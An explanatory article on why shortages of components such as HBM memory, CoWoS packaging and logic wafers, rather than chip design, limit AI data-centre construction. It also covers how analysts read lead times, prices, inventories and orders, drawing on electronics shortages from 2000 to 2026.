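# Why component shortages, more than chip design, limit AI data-centre construction, and how analysts track them

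## What an AI data centre is made of and what it means for one part to hold up the rest

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised computers that companies use to train artificial-intelligence models and run them for users. It differs from an ordinary data centre in its processors. A conventional server relies on a general-purpose processor (CPU), while an AI server does most of its arithmetic on accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The largest buyers are cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which own and operate data centres on a scale few others can afford.

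An accelerator needs fast memory beside it, a circuit board under it, a network to join it to other accelerators, and a building with enough electricity and cooling. Different industries make these things on different schedules, and demand for all of them has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a guide to the research group's estimates of who uses which parts, puts component spending by four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) at $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. When one supplying industry cannot keep up with growth like that, a buyer with money, land and a finished chip design still has to wait.

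### From design file to working rack

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, is a convenient accelerator to follow through the supply chain. It starts as a design, a set of computer files that specify where every transistor and wire goes. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 336 billion transistors across two dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a larger disc. Engineers at design companies such as Nvidia and AMD produce these files. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, with help from firms such as Broadcom and Marvell.

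A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the pattern onto logic wafers, the 12-inch silicon discs on which processors are built layer by layer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced foundry capacity. Rubin uses N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre family of manufacturing processes. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies. At this level of technology, between 50% and 85% of dies typically pass their tests, and the share falls as the dies get larger.

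The dies do the calculating but can hold little data, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores the data and feeds it to them at great speed. An HBM stack consists of DRAM chips, the fast working memory used in ordinary computers, piled vertically and wired together through the silicon. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Nvidia counts 12 chips in a finished Rubin package. Two are processor dies and two, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, are small connecting chips, one for the CPU and one for other GPUs, which leaves eight HBM stacks.

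The interposer sits on a packaging substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the package's very fine connections out to the coarser spacing of the main circuit board. Specialist firms make the substrate, and printed-circuit-board manufacturers make the main board. Large numbers of multilayer ceramic capacitors, or MLCCs, surround the package. These tiny parts, made by electronic-component companies, store charge and steady the voltage when the chip suddenly draws more current. Epoch AI's cost model groups the board and the power-delivery parts as "auxiliary" components and puts their cost at roughly $250 to $800 for each accelerator, depending on its model.

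Server manufacturers turn the boards into working machines. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Dell, HPE, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron among the companies building Rubin systems. The main product is a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and up to 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM for the CPUs. Nvidia counts 1,296 chips in the rack, including HBM stacks, and Wccftech's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems* puts the total number of components at about a million. In July 2026 Nvidia said more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries were involved in making the rack. Data centres also need solid-state drives for long-term storage, which consist mostly of NAND flash, a different kind of memory from DRAM.

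Large models need many racks working together. Copper wires carry very fast signals only a few metres, so over longer distances the racks exchange data as light through glass fibre. Specialist companies make the lasers and the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, and networking companies make the switches that route the traffic. Nvidia now builds some switches with the optics inside the same package as the switch chip.

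The last part is the building, with its grid connection or its own generators, its transformers and its cooling plant. Construction firms, electricity utilities and electrical-equipment makers such as Schneider Electric, Eaton and Vertiv all contribute to it. A 100-megawatt site can support 40,000 Rubin GPUs, according to Nvidia's specifications, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU.

### Designing a chip and making one

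Nvidia makes very little of the accelerator sold under its name. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), which contains its yearly filing to American regulators, describes the company as "fabless", meaning that it leaves the manufacturing to suppliers. It buys wafers from TSMC and Samsung and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and it pays contractors such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing. Of its roughly 42,000 employees at the start of 2026, 31,000 worked in research and development.

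Design is expensive. The *Business* chapter of the same filing puts Nvidia's research and development spending since its founding in 1993 at more than $76.7 billion. But Nvidia pays for a given design only once, and if the design works, the foundry can reuse it for each wafer. Every accelerator made from that design still needs its own piece of a wafer, eight stacks of memory and time on a packaging line.

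Factories therefore need a design before they can make any chips, but the design itself does not limit how many they can make. A late or faulty design can delay every chip that depends on it, though the arithmetic here cannot show whether that happened between 2024 and 2026.

Nvidia tells investors that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure future components and factory capacity.

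### Fixed proportions and the binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input whose supply sets total output, so that more of any other input adds nothing. The idea fits products that need their inputs in fixed proportions, and accelerators come close to that: no number of spare processor dies will stand in for a missing HBM stack. Let S be the supply of an input over some period and *a* the amount of it that one accelerator needs. Then

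output = the smallest of S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, S₃/a₃, and so on through the list of inputs.

Each ratio is the number of accelerators that one input would allow if everything else were plentiful. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief.

Manufacturing wastes material, so estimates of the amounts needed per accelerator have to allow for losses. To estimate how many wafers a given number of accelerators requires, Epoch AI divides that number by the product of three figures: how many accelerators' worth of dies fit on a wafer, the share of dies that pass their tests, and the share of packages that survive assembly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wafer holds dies for 30 accelerators, that 70% of dies pass and that 95% of packages survive. Then 30 × 0.70 × 0.95 is about 20, so each accelerator uses about a twentieth of a wafer. Packaging losses affect the wafer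 count because the good dies in a failed package are scrapped with it. The memory is lost too, so Epoch AI makes the same correction for HBM. Fewer packaging failures therefore save wafers and memory as well as packaging capacity.

Here is a full example. All the numbers are invented, and they already allow for waste.

| Input | Supply in one quarter | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
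| Logic | 100,000 sets of dies | 1 set | 100,000 accelerators |
| Packaging | Capacity for 80,000 packages | 1 package | 80,000 accelerators |
| HBM | 700,000 stacks | 8 stacks | 87,500 accelerators |

Packaging limits output to 80,000 units, leaving 20,000 sets of dies and 60,000 HBM stacks unused at the end of the quarter. If the foundry then delivers another 10,000 sets of dies, the unused stock grows to 30,000 sets and output stays at 80,000.

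Suppose instead that the packaging company expands from 80,000 packages to 90,000. Output rises only to 87,500 accelerators, because the memory then runs out. Memory is now the binding constraint, and the last 2,500 packaging slots stand idle until the memory makers supply another 20,000 stacks. Making the 100,000 accelerators that the logic supply would allow requires both 800,000 stacks and 100,000 packages.

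The same rule applies after the accelerators leave the factory. Nvidia's *Annual Review* lists land, power, cooling, networking and systems as having to grow in parallel. At a Rubin site's 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, the 87,500 accelerators in the example need about 219 megawatts. If the buyers have only 150 megawatts ready, they can run 60,000 accelerators and must store the other 27,500. Memory still limits how many accelerators the factories can make, but power limits how many are running, so expanding memory production in that quarter would only add to the accelerators in storage. It is often unclear whether claims about "the bottleneck" in AI construction refer to the number of accelerators made or the number running.

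Components and power must be available at the right place and time, as well as in sufficient total quantity. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a country can have enough electricity while a particular region lacks the lines and substations to deliver it. For chips, the difficulty is timing. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry finishes the dies about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that the HBM goes into the package about eight weeks before the sale. Packaging can't begin until the HBM is on hand, so a missed delivery can leave finished dies unpackaged.

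A company can draw on its inventory for a while when deliveries fall short, so the supply available in any quarter is new production plus the usable parts already in stock. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, of which $3.8 billion was raw materials, $8.8 billion unfinished products and $8.8 billion finished ones.

### When proportions change, and when a scarce part does not bind

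Each product uses components in fixed proportions, but designers can change those proportions in the next one. Nvidia's H200 accelerator carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 carries 288, so the same amount of memory is enough for only about half as many B300s. The number of chips is therefore a poor guide to which input is short, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives this as a reason for tracking components. A redesign can also use less of a scarce part. If the accelerator in the example needed seven stacks instead of eight, 700,000 stacks would be enough for 100,000 accelerators. Memory would then no longer limit production, but the accelerator would perform somewhat worse and the redesign would take time.

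An accelerator's specification sometimes changes slightly without a new chip. Tom's Hardware gave the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow between memory and processor, as 22 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were having trouble reaching the speeds Nvidia had asked for and expected early shipments to be closer to 20. Nvidia's product page lists 19.2, which fits the SemiAnalysis account but does not prove that memory was the reason. "Supply" has to mean parts good enough for the job, so an HBM stack that misses the speed required for an accelerator adds nothing to that accelerator's supply, even if it adds to the industry's total.

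A part can also be scarce and expensive without being the one that holds up the rest. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that this was true of advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The foundries were busy, but the four big American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of leading-edge output. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment, and an AI chip designer who wanted more wafers could outbid the companies behind those products. Epoch AI calls this a "softer constraint". There were few other buyers of HBM and CoWoS to outbid, because Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used over 90% of each in 2025 (its more detailed model puts CoWoS at 87%). Further growth in accelerator output had to wait for new HBM and CoWoS capacity.

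The S in the formula is the amount that AI buyers can get in the period. For some inputs a higher price will increase it, so the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. Over a few weeks, paying more will get buyers almost no extra supply. Over a quarter or two, they may be able to outbid phone makers for wafers. Over several years, companies can build factories, and today's limit may matter very little.

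Cost is also a poor guide to which part will hold up the rest, because the formula contains no prices. HBM made up about 60% of the four designers' component spending in 2025, while boards, power parts and the other auxiliary components made up about 10%. But an accelerator without a few hundred dollars' worth of board and capacitors is as useless as one without memory, so a buyer who has everything else has good reason to pay several times the usual price for them.

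## What earlier electronics shortages taught analysts to measure, 2000 to 2023

Suppliers do not publish how many usable parts they can deliver to each customer, so outsiders can rarely fill in the formula for a binding constraint directly. They infer scarcity from signs such as how long buyers wait, what they pay and how much stock they hold. Most of these measures are older than the AI boom, and several indicated the greatest scarcity shortly before a shortage turned into a glut.

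### Cisco's backlog, 2000–01

Cisco, the American maker of internet routers and switches, could not meet demand in 2000. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said in the company's April 2001 profit warning that demand had exceeded expectations through most of 2000. Customers tired of waiting began ordering from several distributors at once, according to MHL News' *Market Trends*. Cisco stockpiled components, hired workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts.

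Cisco's profits did not signal the coming fall in sales. In the quarter to January 2001, its adjusted profit was $1.33 billion, 48% more than a year earlier. In February the company forecast flat sales for the rest of its financial year. By April it expected sales for the current quarter to be 30% lower than in the previous quarter, according to Internet News' *Cisco Warning Sobers Street*. Its backlog, meaning orders received but not yet filled, had disappeared because customers cancelled their duplicate orders and new orders did not arrive.

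Cisco's annual report for 2001 records a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, about a tenth of the year's sales. The company said it had built up stocks of components with long lead times and committed to buying more. By July it had used $572 million of the money set aside, including $329 million to settle purchase commitments and only $105 million for scrapped inventory. Anyone who looked only at the stock in Cisco's warehouses would therefore have underestimated the risk. Sales still rose 18% for the full year, but gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, fell from 64.4% to 49.7%. The inventory charge accounts for about nine of the roughly 15 percentage points lost.

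The useful warning sign was trouble among Cisco's customers. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the telephone companies Sprint and WorldCom had cut their spending in December 2000, four months before Cisco's own warning, and that some smaller carriers had gone bust.

It is harder to determine how much of the loss came from duplicate orders. Cisco blamed a sudden fall in demand. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase also announced large write-downs in the first half of 2001, which fits a general collapse in network spending. But these companies served many of the same customers, who had the same reasons to over-order from all of them.

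Erica Plambeck of Stanford and Mor Armony of New York University modelled how duplicate orders mislead suppliers. A supplier that mistakes duplicates for real orders overestimates demand. When customers cancel the duplicates, the supplier counts the cancellations as lost sales and concludes that customers will not tolerate delay, which gives it a second reason to build too much capacity. Plambeck told MHL News that Intel and other chip companies considered bookings data irrelevant because they could not separate duplicates from true demand. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) recounts that Intel responded to a processor shortage in November 1999 by planning another plant, and about a year later was blaming disappointing sales on cancellations by large customers.

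### Why orders exaggerate demand

The standard explanation comes from Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), which defines the bullwhip effect as the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, by an amount that grows with each step away from the final buyer. Procter & Gamble noticed the effect in orders for nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied widely, and Procter & Gamble's own orders for materials varied even more.

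Lee and colleagues trace the effect to four ordinary business practices, each rational for the company doing it: forecasting from recent orders, competing for rationed goods, ordering in batches and buying ahead when the price is low.

Forecasting does damage even when nobody is trying to game the system. A retailer whose sales jump will replace what it sold and also order extra, because it now expects higher sales during the weeks it must wait for delivery. In the model, a number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly one period's sales carry over into the next, and L is the lead time in periods. Dividing the authors' result by the variance of sales (the usual measure of how widely they swing) gives

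variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρᴸ⁺¹)(1 − ρᴸ⁺²) ÷ (1 − ρ).

With ρ at 0.8, the ratio is 1.6 if goods arrive at once and 8.2 if they take twelve periods. The supplier sees only the orders and bases its forecasts on them, so its orders to its own suppliers swing even more. The model assumes that retailers can return surplus goods at no cost, which few chip buyers can do, but the authors argue that this assumption matters little when lead times are short and sales are fairly steady.

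Rationing distorts orders further. Suppose two buyers need 100 units each, but the supplier has only 100 and shares them out in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 200 while the other orders 100, the first gets 67. Once both realise this and order 200, each gets 50 again, and the supplier has orders for 400 units from customers who need 200. In the model, orders do not grow without limit because buyers do not know in advance how much the supplier will produce, and they risk being left with unwanted stock.

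In double ordering, buyers play the same game across several suppliers. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article for managers, describes DRAM buyers in the 1980s who ordered from several suppliers, took the first delivery and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, it could not tell real orders from phantom ones, and it lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity after many resellers cancelled.

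Lee and colleagues conclude that orders during rationing have "little or even negative informational value" to the manufacturer. Their remedies include allocating scarce goods by past sales and making buyers commit to their orders. Under one common contract, the buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% after another four, and is then bound by it. If customers can cancel without penalty, a large backlog is weak evidence of demand.

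Other researchers put more of the blame on human error. In John Sterman's experiments with a supply-chain game, players kept ordering because they forgot about goods already on the way. Lee and colleagues accept that this happens but show that sensible players would produce a bullwhip effect too. Later data support the rationing part of their account. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, which follows 73 stores and 3,251 products over 1,370 days, found that stores rushed to stockpile when they expected their supplier to run short. These runs raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. The increase is modest, but the data come from a retail chain with one supplier, so stores could not place the same order elsewhere.

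### What a longer lead time does to orders

A lengthening lead time inflates orders even if every buyer is honest and forecasts perfectly. Take a manufacturer that uses 100 capacitors a week. To keep its production line running, it needs enough on order to cover the wait:

outstanding orders = weekly use × lead time.

A company that uses 100 capacitors a week needs 1,200 on order when the lead time is 12 weeks. If the lead time rises to 40 weeks, it needs 4,000 on order, even though it still uses 100 a week.

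The effect on new orders depends on how fast the lead time changes. If it grows by one week each week, the manufacturer orders 100 capacitors a week to replace those it used and another 100 to cover the extra week of waiting. The supplier receives orders for 200 a week for the 28 weeks in which the lead time rises from 12 weeks to 40, and could easily conclude that demand has doubled. If the lead time then shrinks at the same speed, the manufacturer has 100 more capacitors on order each week than it needs, so it orders nothing for 28 weeks.

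The process can keep itself going. If the supplier can make only 100 capacitors a week, orders for 200 add 100 to its queue, or one more week of production. The supplier then quotes the next customer a lead time that is a week longer, so orders stay at 200. Thurer and colleagues (2022) discuss a related loop, which production planners have called the "lead time syndrome" since the 1970s. Planners respond to late deliveries by allowing more time, so they release orders earlier, which lengthens the queue.

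Double ordering inflates orders further. If the manufacturer also orders the same 4,000 capacitors from a second supplier, the two suppliers together have orders for 8,000, even though the manufacturer's consumption has not changed.

### Memory and capacitors, 2017–18

DRAM and multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) ran short in 2017 and 2018. Phones and cars were using more capacitors, and manufacturers had moved production towards smaller, more profitable types. Buyers faced long waits and steep price rises.

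Memory makers' operating profits were a poor guide to later demand and prices. SK hynix's operating profit reached 6.47 trillion won in the third quarter of 2018, then a record, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix*. In a statement reproduced by TechPowerUp, the company blamed the following year's weaker demand and falling prices on customers' inventories and cautious buying. Customers had built up those inventories while SK hynix was earning its record profits. Spot prices gave an earlier warning, as they slipped for much of 2018 while DRAM contract prices held until the autumn. Monthly sales figures from Taiwanese capacitor makers such as Yageo also showed a decline late that year, before the companies' quarterly accounts were available.

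Some shortages persisted despite the downturn. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, lists capacitors and substrates among the parts that were already hard to obtain before 2020.

### The chip shortage of 2020–23

The pandemic increased sales of computers and games consoles just as it closed factories. Carmakers expected a slump and cancelled chip orders, then struggled to regain their places in the queue. Fires and a winter storm stopped production at several plants.

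More than 150 companies answered the Commerce Department's questions in late 2021. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of these chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five, and chip factories had run at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020. These figures were a sound warning that supply had become fragile enough for a two- or three-week closure at one chip plant to stop a customer's factory. But the stock figure covers only the products that buyers found hardest to get, so it is a limited guide to their other stock.

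The inquiry found no evidence of hoarding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*. Buyers could still have been double ordering, because an order does not count as stock until the supplier delivers it. By September 2022, Chris Rolland, an analyst at the trading and research firm Susquehanna, was writing about over-ordering and growing inventories, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022).

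Rolland's average lead time was the figure newspapers quoted most, but it was slow to reflect weakening demand. It stood at 25.8 weeks in December 2021, peaked at 27.1 in May 2022 and was still 26.8 in August, when phone and computer sales were already slowing. In March 2023 it was only about four weeks below the peak, although Micron's quarterly revenue had fallen 57% over roughly the same period, from $8.64 billion to $3.69 billion. The average was not exactly wrong, because many chips were still scarce, but it was no use for tracking the memory market.

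Some lead times fell much more than the average. In July 2022 Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief* (2022) reported that some of Susquehanna's company-level figures had dropped by as much as 45%, with memory, power-management chips and microcontrollers among the largest declines. The figure for field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase, stayed at 52 weeks because Susquehanna capped the series there, so the true wait may have been longer.

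Lead-time series also differ. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner*, which uses data from the firm LevaData, puts the peak at 36 weeks in January 2022, nine weeks longer and four months earlier than Susquehanna's. Susquehanna had recently added data sources and revised its past figures, according to SemiMedia's *Bloomberg* (2022). A reading from one series therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the peak of another.

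Quoted lead times can also differ from real ones. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) explains that distributors hesitated to shorten their quotes in early 2023 because they feared that customers would cancel orders. As the arithmetic above shows, a buyer who hears that the wait has fallen from 40 weeks to 30 has ten weeks of orders too many, and so has a reason to cancel.

### The memory glut of 2022–23

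Memory makers went from record sales to record losses in less than a year. SK hynix's quarterly sales reached a record 13.8 trillion won in the second quarter of 2022. By the fourth quarter they had fallen to 7.7 trillion won, and the company had made its first quarterly operating loss in ten years. In the first quarter of 2023 it lost 67 won on every 100 won of sales, according to company results carried by TechPowerUp (2023). For all of 2023, SK hynix (2024) reported an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won, a margin of −24%, compared with +15% in 2022.

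Inventory was the clearest warning sign. Analysts usually measure it in weeks, dividing the value of stock by the weekly cost of goods sold. Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) gives the figures for the peak of the boom. In the year to early September 2022, Micron earned a gross margin of 45%, and its inventories grew by $2.2 billion to $6.7 billion. The goods it sold in the last quarter of that year cost $4.0 billion to make, so it held about 22 weeks of stock. According to Insider Monkey's earnings-call transcript (2023), six months later Micron held about 235 days, or 34 weeks, of stock before it wrote down the value by $1.4 billion.

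Micron's income statement in September 2022 showed little of this. Over the next year, the company's revenue halved to $15.5 billion, its gross margin fell to −9% and it lost $5.8 billion.

Write-downs also distort margins in later quarters. Micron reported a gross margin of −10.8% for the quarter that ended in August 2023, up from −17.8% the quarter before. It had already written down some of the chips it sold that quarter, which lowered its recorded cost of sales by $563 million. Without that reduction, the margin would have been about −25%.

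### The indicators still in use

Companies, governments and research firms still published versions of all these measures in 2026. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, surveys memory prices. SEMI, a trade association for chip-equipment and materials makers, tracks factory projects. The Global Electronics Association (formerly IPC) publishes a book-to-bill ratio for North American circuit-board makers.

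| Indicator | What it measures | Publisher | Leads or lags | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Wait between order and delivery | Distributors, by part; research firms, as averages | Rises early, falls late | Quotes stay long after parts are available; averages mix scarce and plentiful parts |
| Spot price | Price of immediate purchase | TrendForce, daily | Usually leads contract prices | Small market, open to speculation |
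| Contract price | Price large buyers negotiate for a period | TrendForce, monthly or quarterly | Follows spot prices | Stays fixed between negotiations; private terms can differ |
| Weeks of inventory | Stock divided by weekly cost of sales | Companies, quarterly | Suppliers' stocks can rise before profits fall | Omits customers' stocks and purchase commitments; write-downs shrink it |
| Book-to-bill ratio | New orders divided by sales invoiced | Global Electronics Association, monthly | Leads sales | Counts duplicate orders as demand |
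| Factory utilisation | Production as a share of capacity | Some foundries, such as UMC and SMIC, quarterly | Moves with production | Cannot show how far demand exceeds a full factory |
| Expansion announcements | Planned factories and capital expenditure | Companies; SEMI | Lead output, often by years | Companies delay, shrink or cancel projects |
| Gross and operating margin | Share of sales left after production costs, and after all operating costs | Companies, quarterly | Lag prices | Highest near the peak; write-downs distort them |
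| Taiwanese monthly revenue | Sales of each listed company | Companies, by the 10th of the next month | Moves with sales, ahead of quarterly accounts | Does not separate price from quantity; holidays distort it |
| Korean exports | Value of chips shipped abroad | Government, with early figures for the first 10 and 20 days | Moves with shipments | Price and product mix can hide flat volumes |

Of these measures, the book-to-bill ratio is the most vulnerable to the ordering problems described above. A ratio above 1 means orders are arriving faster than the supplier is filling them, which normally points to growth. In the capacitor example, the supplier ships 100 units a week throughout, but receives orders for 200 a week while the lead time lengthens and none while it shrinks, so the ratio falls from 2 to 0. The actual circuit-board ratio uses three months of data, which smooths the swings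 but still counts duplicate orders.

Taiwanese revenues and Korean exports, by contrast, cover only goods that someone has bought or shipped, so they exclude phantom orders that customers later cancel. But they include goods bought only to stockpile, and they rise when prices do. S&P Global's *Electronics Supply Chain Outlook* (2026) separates price from volume by dividing the value of Korean memory exports by the number of units. The average value per unit in December 2025 was 42% higher than a year earlier. That figure overstates the price rise for any one product, because Korea was also exporting more HBM, which costs far more than ordinary memory.

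General surveys are less useful when demand from one kind of customer is booming. S&P Global's index of new orders at consumer-electronics makers stood at 46.9 in the same month, where a reading below 50 means orders fell. Meanwhile, makers of AI servers were struggling to get memory. An analyst who used the consumer index to judge demand for DRAM would have wrongly concluded that it was weak.

A single indicator seldom distinguishes real scarcity from panic buying, since both bring long lead times, high prices and full order books. Customers' stocks and spending distinguish them better. If lead times lengthen while customers' stocks fall and the products containing the parts keep selling, the shortage is probably real. Growing stocks at customers and suppliers suggest that orders have exceeded use, whatever the quoted lead time. However, customers' stocks are the hardest of these figures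 to obtain, and companies may deliberately hold extra parts after a bad shortage.

### From an announcement to usable parts

Expansion announcements look further ahead than any other indicator, but the parts they promise arrive only after a series of delays.

A company first secures funding, though it may announce the factory before its board has approved all the money or while it is still negotiating subsidies and customers' deposits. Builders then put up the shell and install power and water supplies. Next they fit out the cleanroom, where filters keep dust away from the wafers. A finished shell cannot produce anything without a cleanroom, and companies sometimes leave one empty until the market improves.

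The machines have their own lead times, so a manufacturer that waits until the cleanroom is ready to order them will lose more time. Engineers must install and tune them, then make trial batches. Customers test samples from the new line before they will put the parts in their products, and if the samples fail, the manufacturer may have to adjust the process. Volume production begins only after approval, and at first the line usually makes fewer good parts than it will later. A new chip factory commonly takes two years or more to complete these steps. Adding machines to an existing cleanroom is quicker, so two announced investments of the same size can add very different amounts of supply in the next year.

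During the chip shortage, the U.S. Department of Commerce cited forecasts that the chip industry's capital expenditure would reach nearly $150 billion in 2021, having never before exceeded $115 billion in a year. The department expected some of the earlier investments to start producing in the second half of 2022, but by then demand for phones and computers was weakening. Intel first aimed to start production at a new site in Ohio in 2025, and that year it postponed the start to 2030 or 2031.

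Companies also cut investment and production when prices fall. Micron reduced its net capital expenditure from $12.0 billion in the year to September 2022 to $7.0 billion in the year after. In its June 2023 results, it announced that it was cutting the number of wafers it started by close to 30%. Micron can reverse that cut within months by restarting idle machines, but cleanrooms it did not build in 2023 would not be available in the next shortage.

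## Advanced packaging and then processor wafers run short, 2023 to 2026

While memory makers were cutting production in 2023, companies that wanted AI accelerators were waiting for TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Packaging was probably the main limit on accelerator output until early 2025, when memory became harder to get. By 2026 accelerator designers were also short of logic wafers, which they had previously secured by outbidding phone and computer makers.

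### How CoWoS works

TSMC first makes the interposer by printing fine metal wires on a 12-inch wafer and filling deep holes in the silicon with copper, which will carry power and signals through to the other side. Machines then place tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer and solder them to it with thousands of tiny bumps. This step is the "chip on wafer" in CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, adds larger solder bumps and saws the wafer into separate packages. Finally, it solders each package to a substrate and tests it.

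Nvidia's Hopper accelerators and chips from Google, AMD and Amazon used this version, CoWoS-S. Epoch AI estimates that 95% to 99% of CoWoS-S packages work. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needed a larger package that joins several processor dies, so TSMC used CoWoS-L. It connects neighbouring chips with small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon interposer. Early yields were lower, but improved after a late-2024 change to one of the Blackwell chip's masks (the stencils for its circuits).

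TSMC had offered CoWoS since the early 2010s, but few products needed it. Phones and personal computers use cheaper packages because their processors do not sit beside HBM. CoWoS was mainly for expensive, low-volume chips used in networks, supercomputers and data centres, so TSMC had little reason to build more packaging lines than those chips required. This is the most likely reason capacity was so small when orders for accelerators rose sharply in 2023.

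TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on year-end estimates from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes, which follow the chip industry. The estimates are 13,000–16,000 wafers a month for 2023, 35,000–40,000 for 2024, 65,000–75,000 for 2025 and 90,000–110,000 for 2026. Based on the middle of each range, TSMC added 23,000 wafers a month in 2024, 32,500 in 2025 and 30,000 in 2026.

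Wafers per month is an imperfect measure of how many accelerators TSMC can package, because packages are growing. Engineers measure package size in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. In October 2026 TSMC was mass-producing packages of five reticles and developing others of nine and 14, according to the earnings-call transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. By area alone, a wafer has room for 16 packages of five reticles but only five packages of 14 reticles. A 14-reticle package would hold more chips, but TSMC would need about three times as many wafers to make the same number of packages.

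### Epoch AI's estimate of who used the supply

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of CoWoS capacity, HBM and advanced logic went into chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It started with the number of chips each company sold, inferred mostly from revenue and average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it added chips and parts that went into inventory during the year. It then calculated how much of each component those chips needed, allowing for manufacturing losses.

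| Component | Basis of the supply estimate | Time before sale | Supply for chips sold in 2025 | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for its 90% market share | 16 weeks | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the market's value | 8 weeks | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS | Trade estimates of year-end capacity | 8 weeks | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

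An accelerator sold in January 2025 used a logic wafer from about September 2024 and a packaging slot from November, so Epoch AI compared chips sold during the year with component supply from correspondingly earlier periods. This adjustment matters most when supply is growing quickly. The trade estimates imply about 645,000 CoWoS wafers for calendar year 2025, 7% more than the middle of Epoch AI's range. Dividing by that total would lower a 90% share to 84%.

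Because few of the inputs are certain, Epoch AI gave each one a low, a likely and a high value, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value from each range and recalculated the shares. It reports the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results. Plausible errors in wafer prices or yields are much too small to explain the difference between 12% of logic and over 90% of packaging.

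The simulation may still understate the uncertainty because it draws each value independently. If the trade publications repeat one another's figures for CoWoS capacity, for example, the low and high values could both be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI also had to guess what companies' inventories contain. It assumed that half of the unfinished chips had already received memory and packaging, but in a later model the figure for Nvidia was about 70%. Epoch AI made no inventory adjustment for Google or Amazon, so its estimates of their shares are probably too low.

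Other estimates of packaging use are fairly similar. Epoch AI's later model puts 2025 use of CoWoS wafers at about 377,000 for Nvidia, 81,000 for Google and 55,000 for AMD. The bank JP Morgan estimated 52,000 for AMD and 96,000 for Broadcom, Google's design partner, but the Broadcom figure may include chips for other customers.

### Why a high share does not prove a shortage

AI companies' shares of supply are not enough to establish Epoch AI's conclusion that packaging and memory were the main limits in 2025. HBM and CoWoS have few other buyers, so AI companies would take most of the supply even in a glut.

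The percentages for packaging and memory measure different things. For CoWoS packaging, Epoch AI divided use by capacity, so a share near 100% means the lines were full. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it divided by the value of sales, so the share does not show whether production lines were full. Epoch AI estimates that four companies bought 97% of the HBM sold in the last quarter of 2025, but they could have done so even if a third of the production lines had been idle. Evidence of an HBM shortage has to come from prices, factory utilisation or orders that suppliers could not fill.

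The four designers' share of HBM purchases can also be low when supplies are tight. In the last quarter of 2024 they bought only 64% of HBM, but much of the rest went to Chinese companies that were stockpiling before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped about seven million stacks to China that December.

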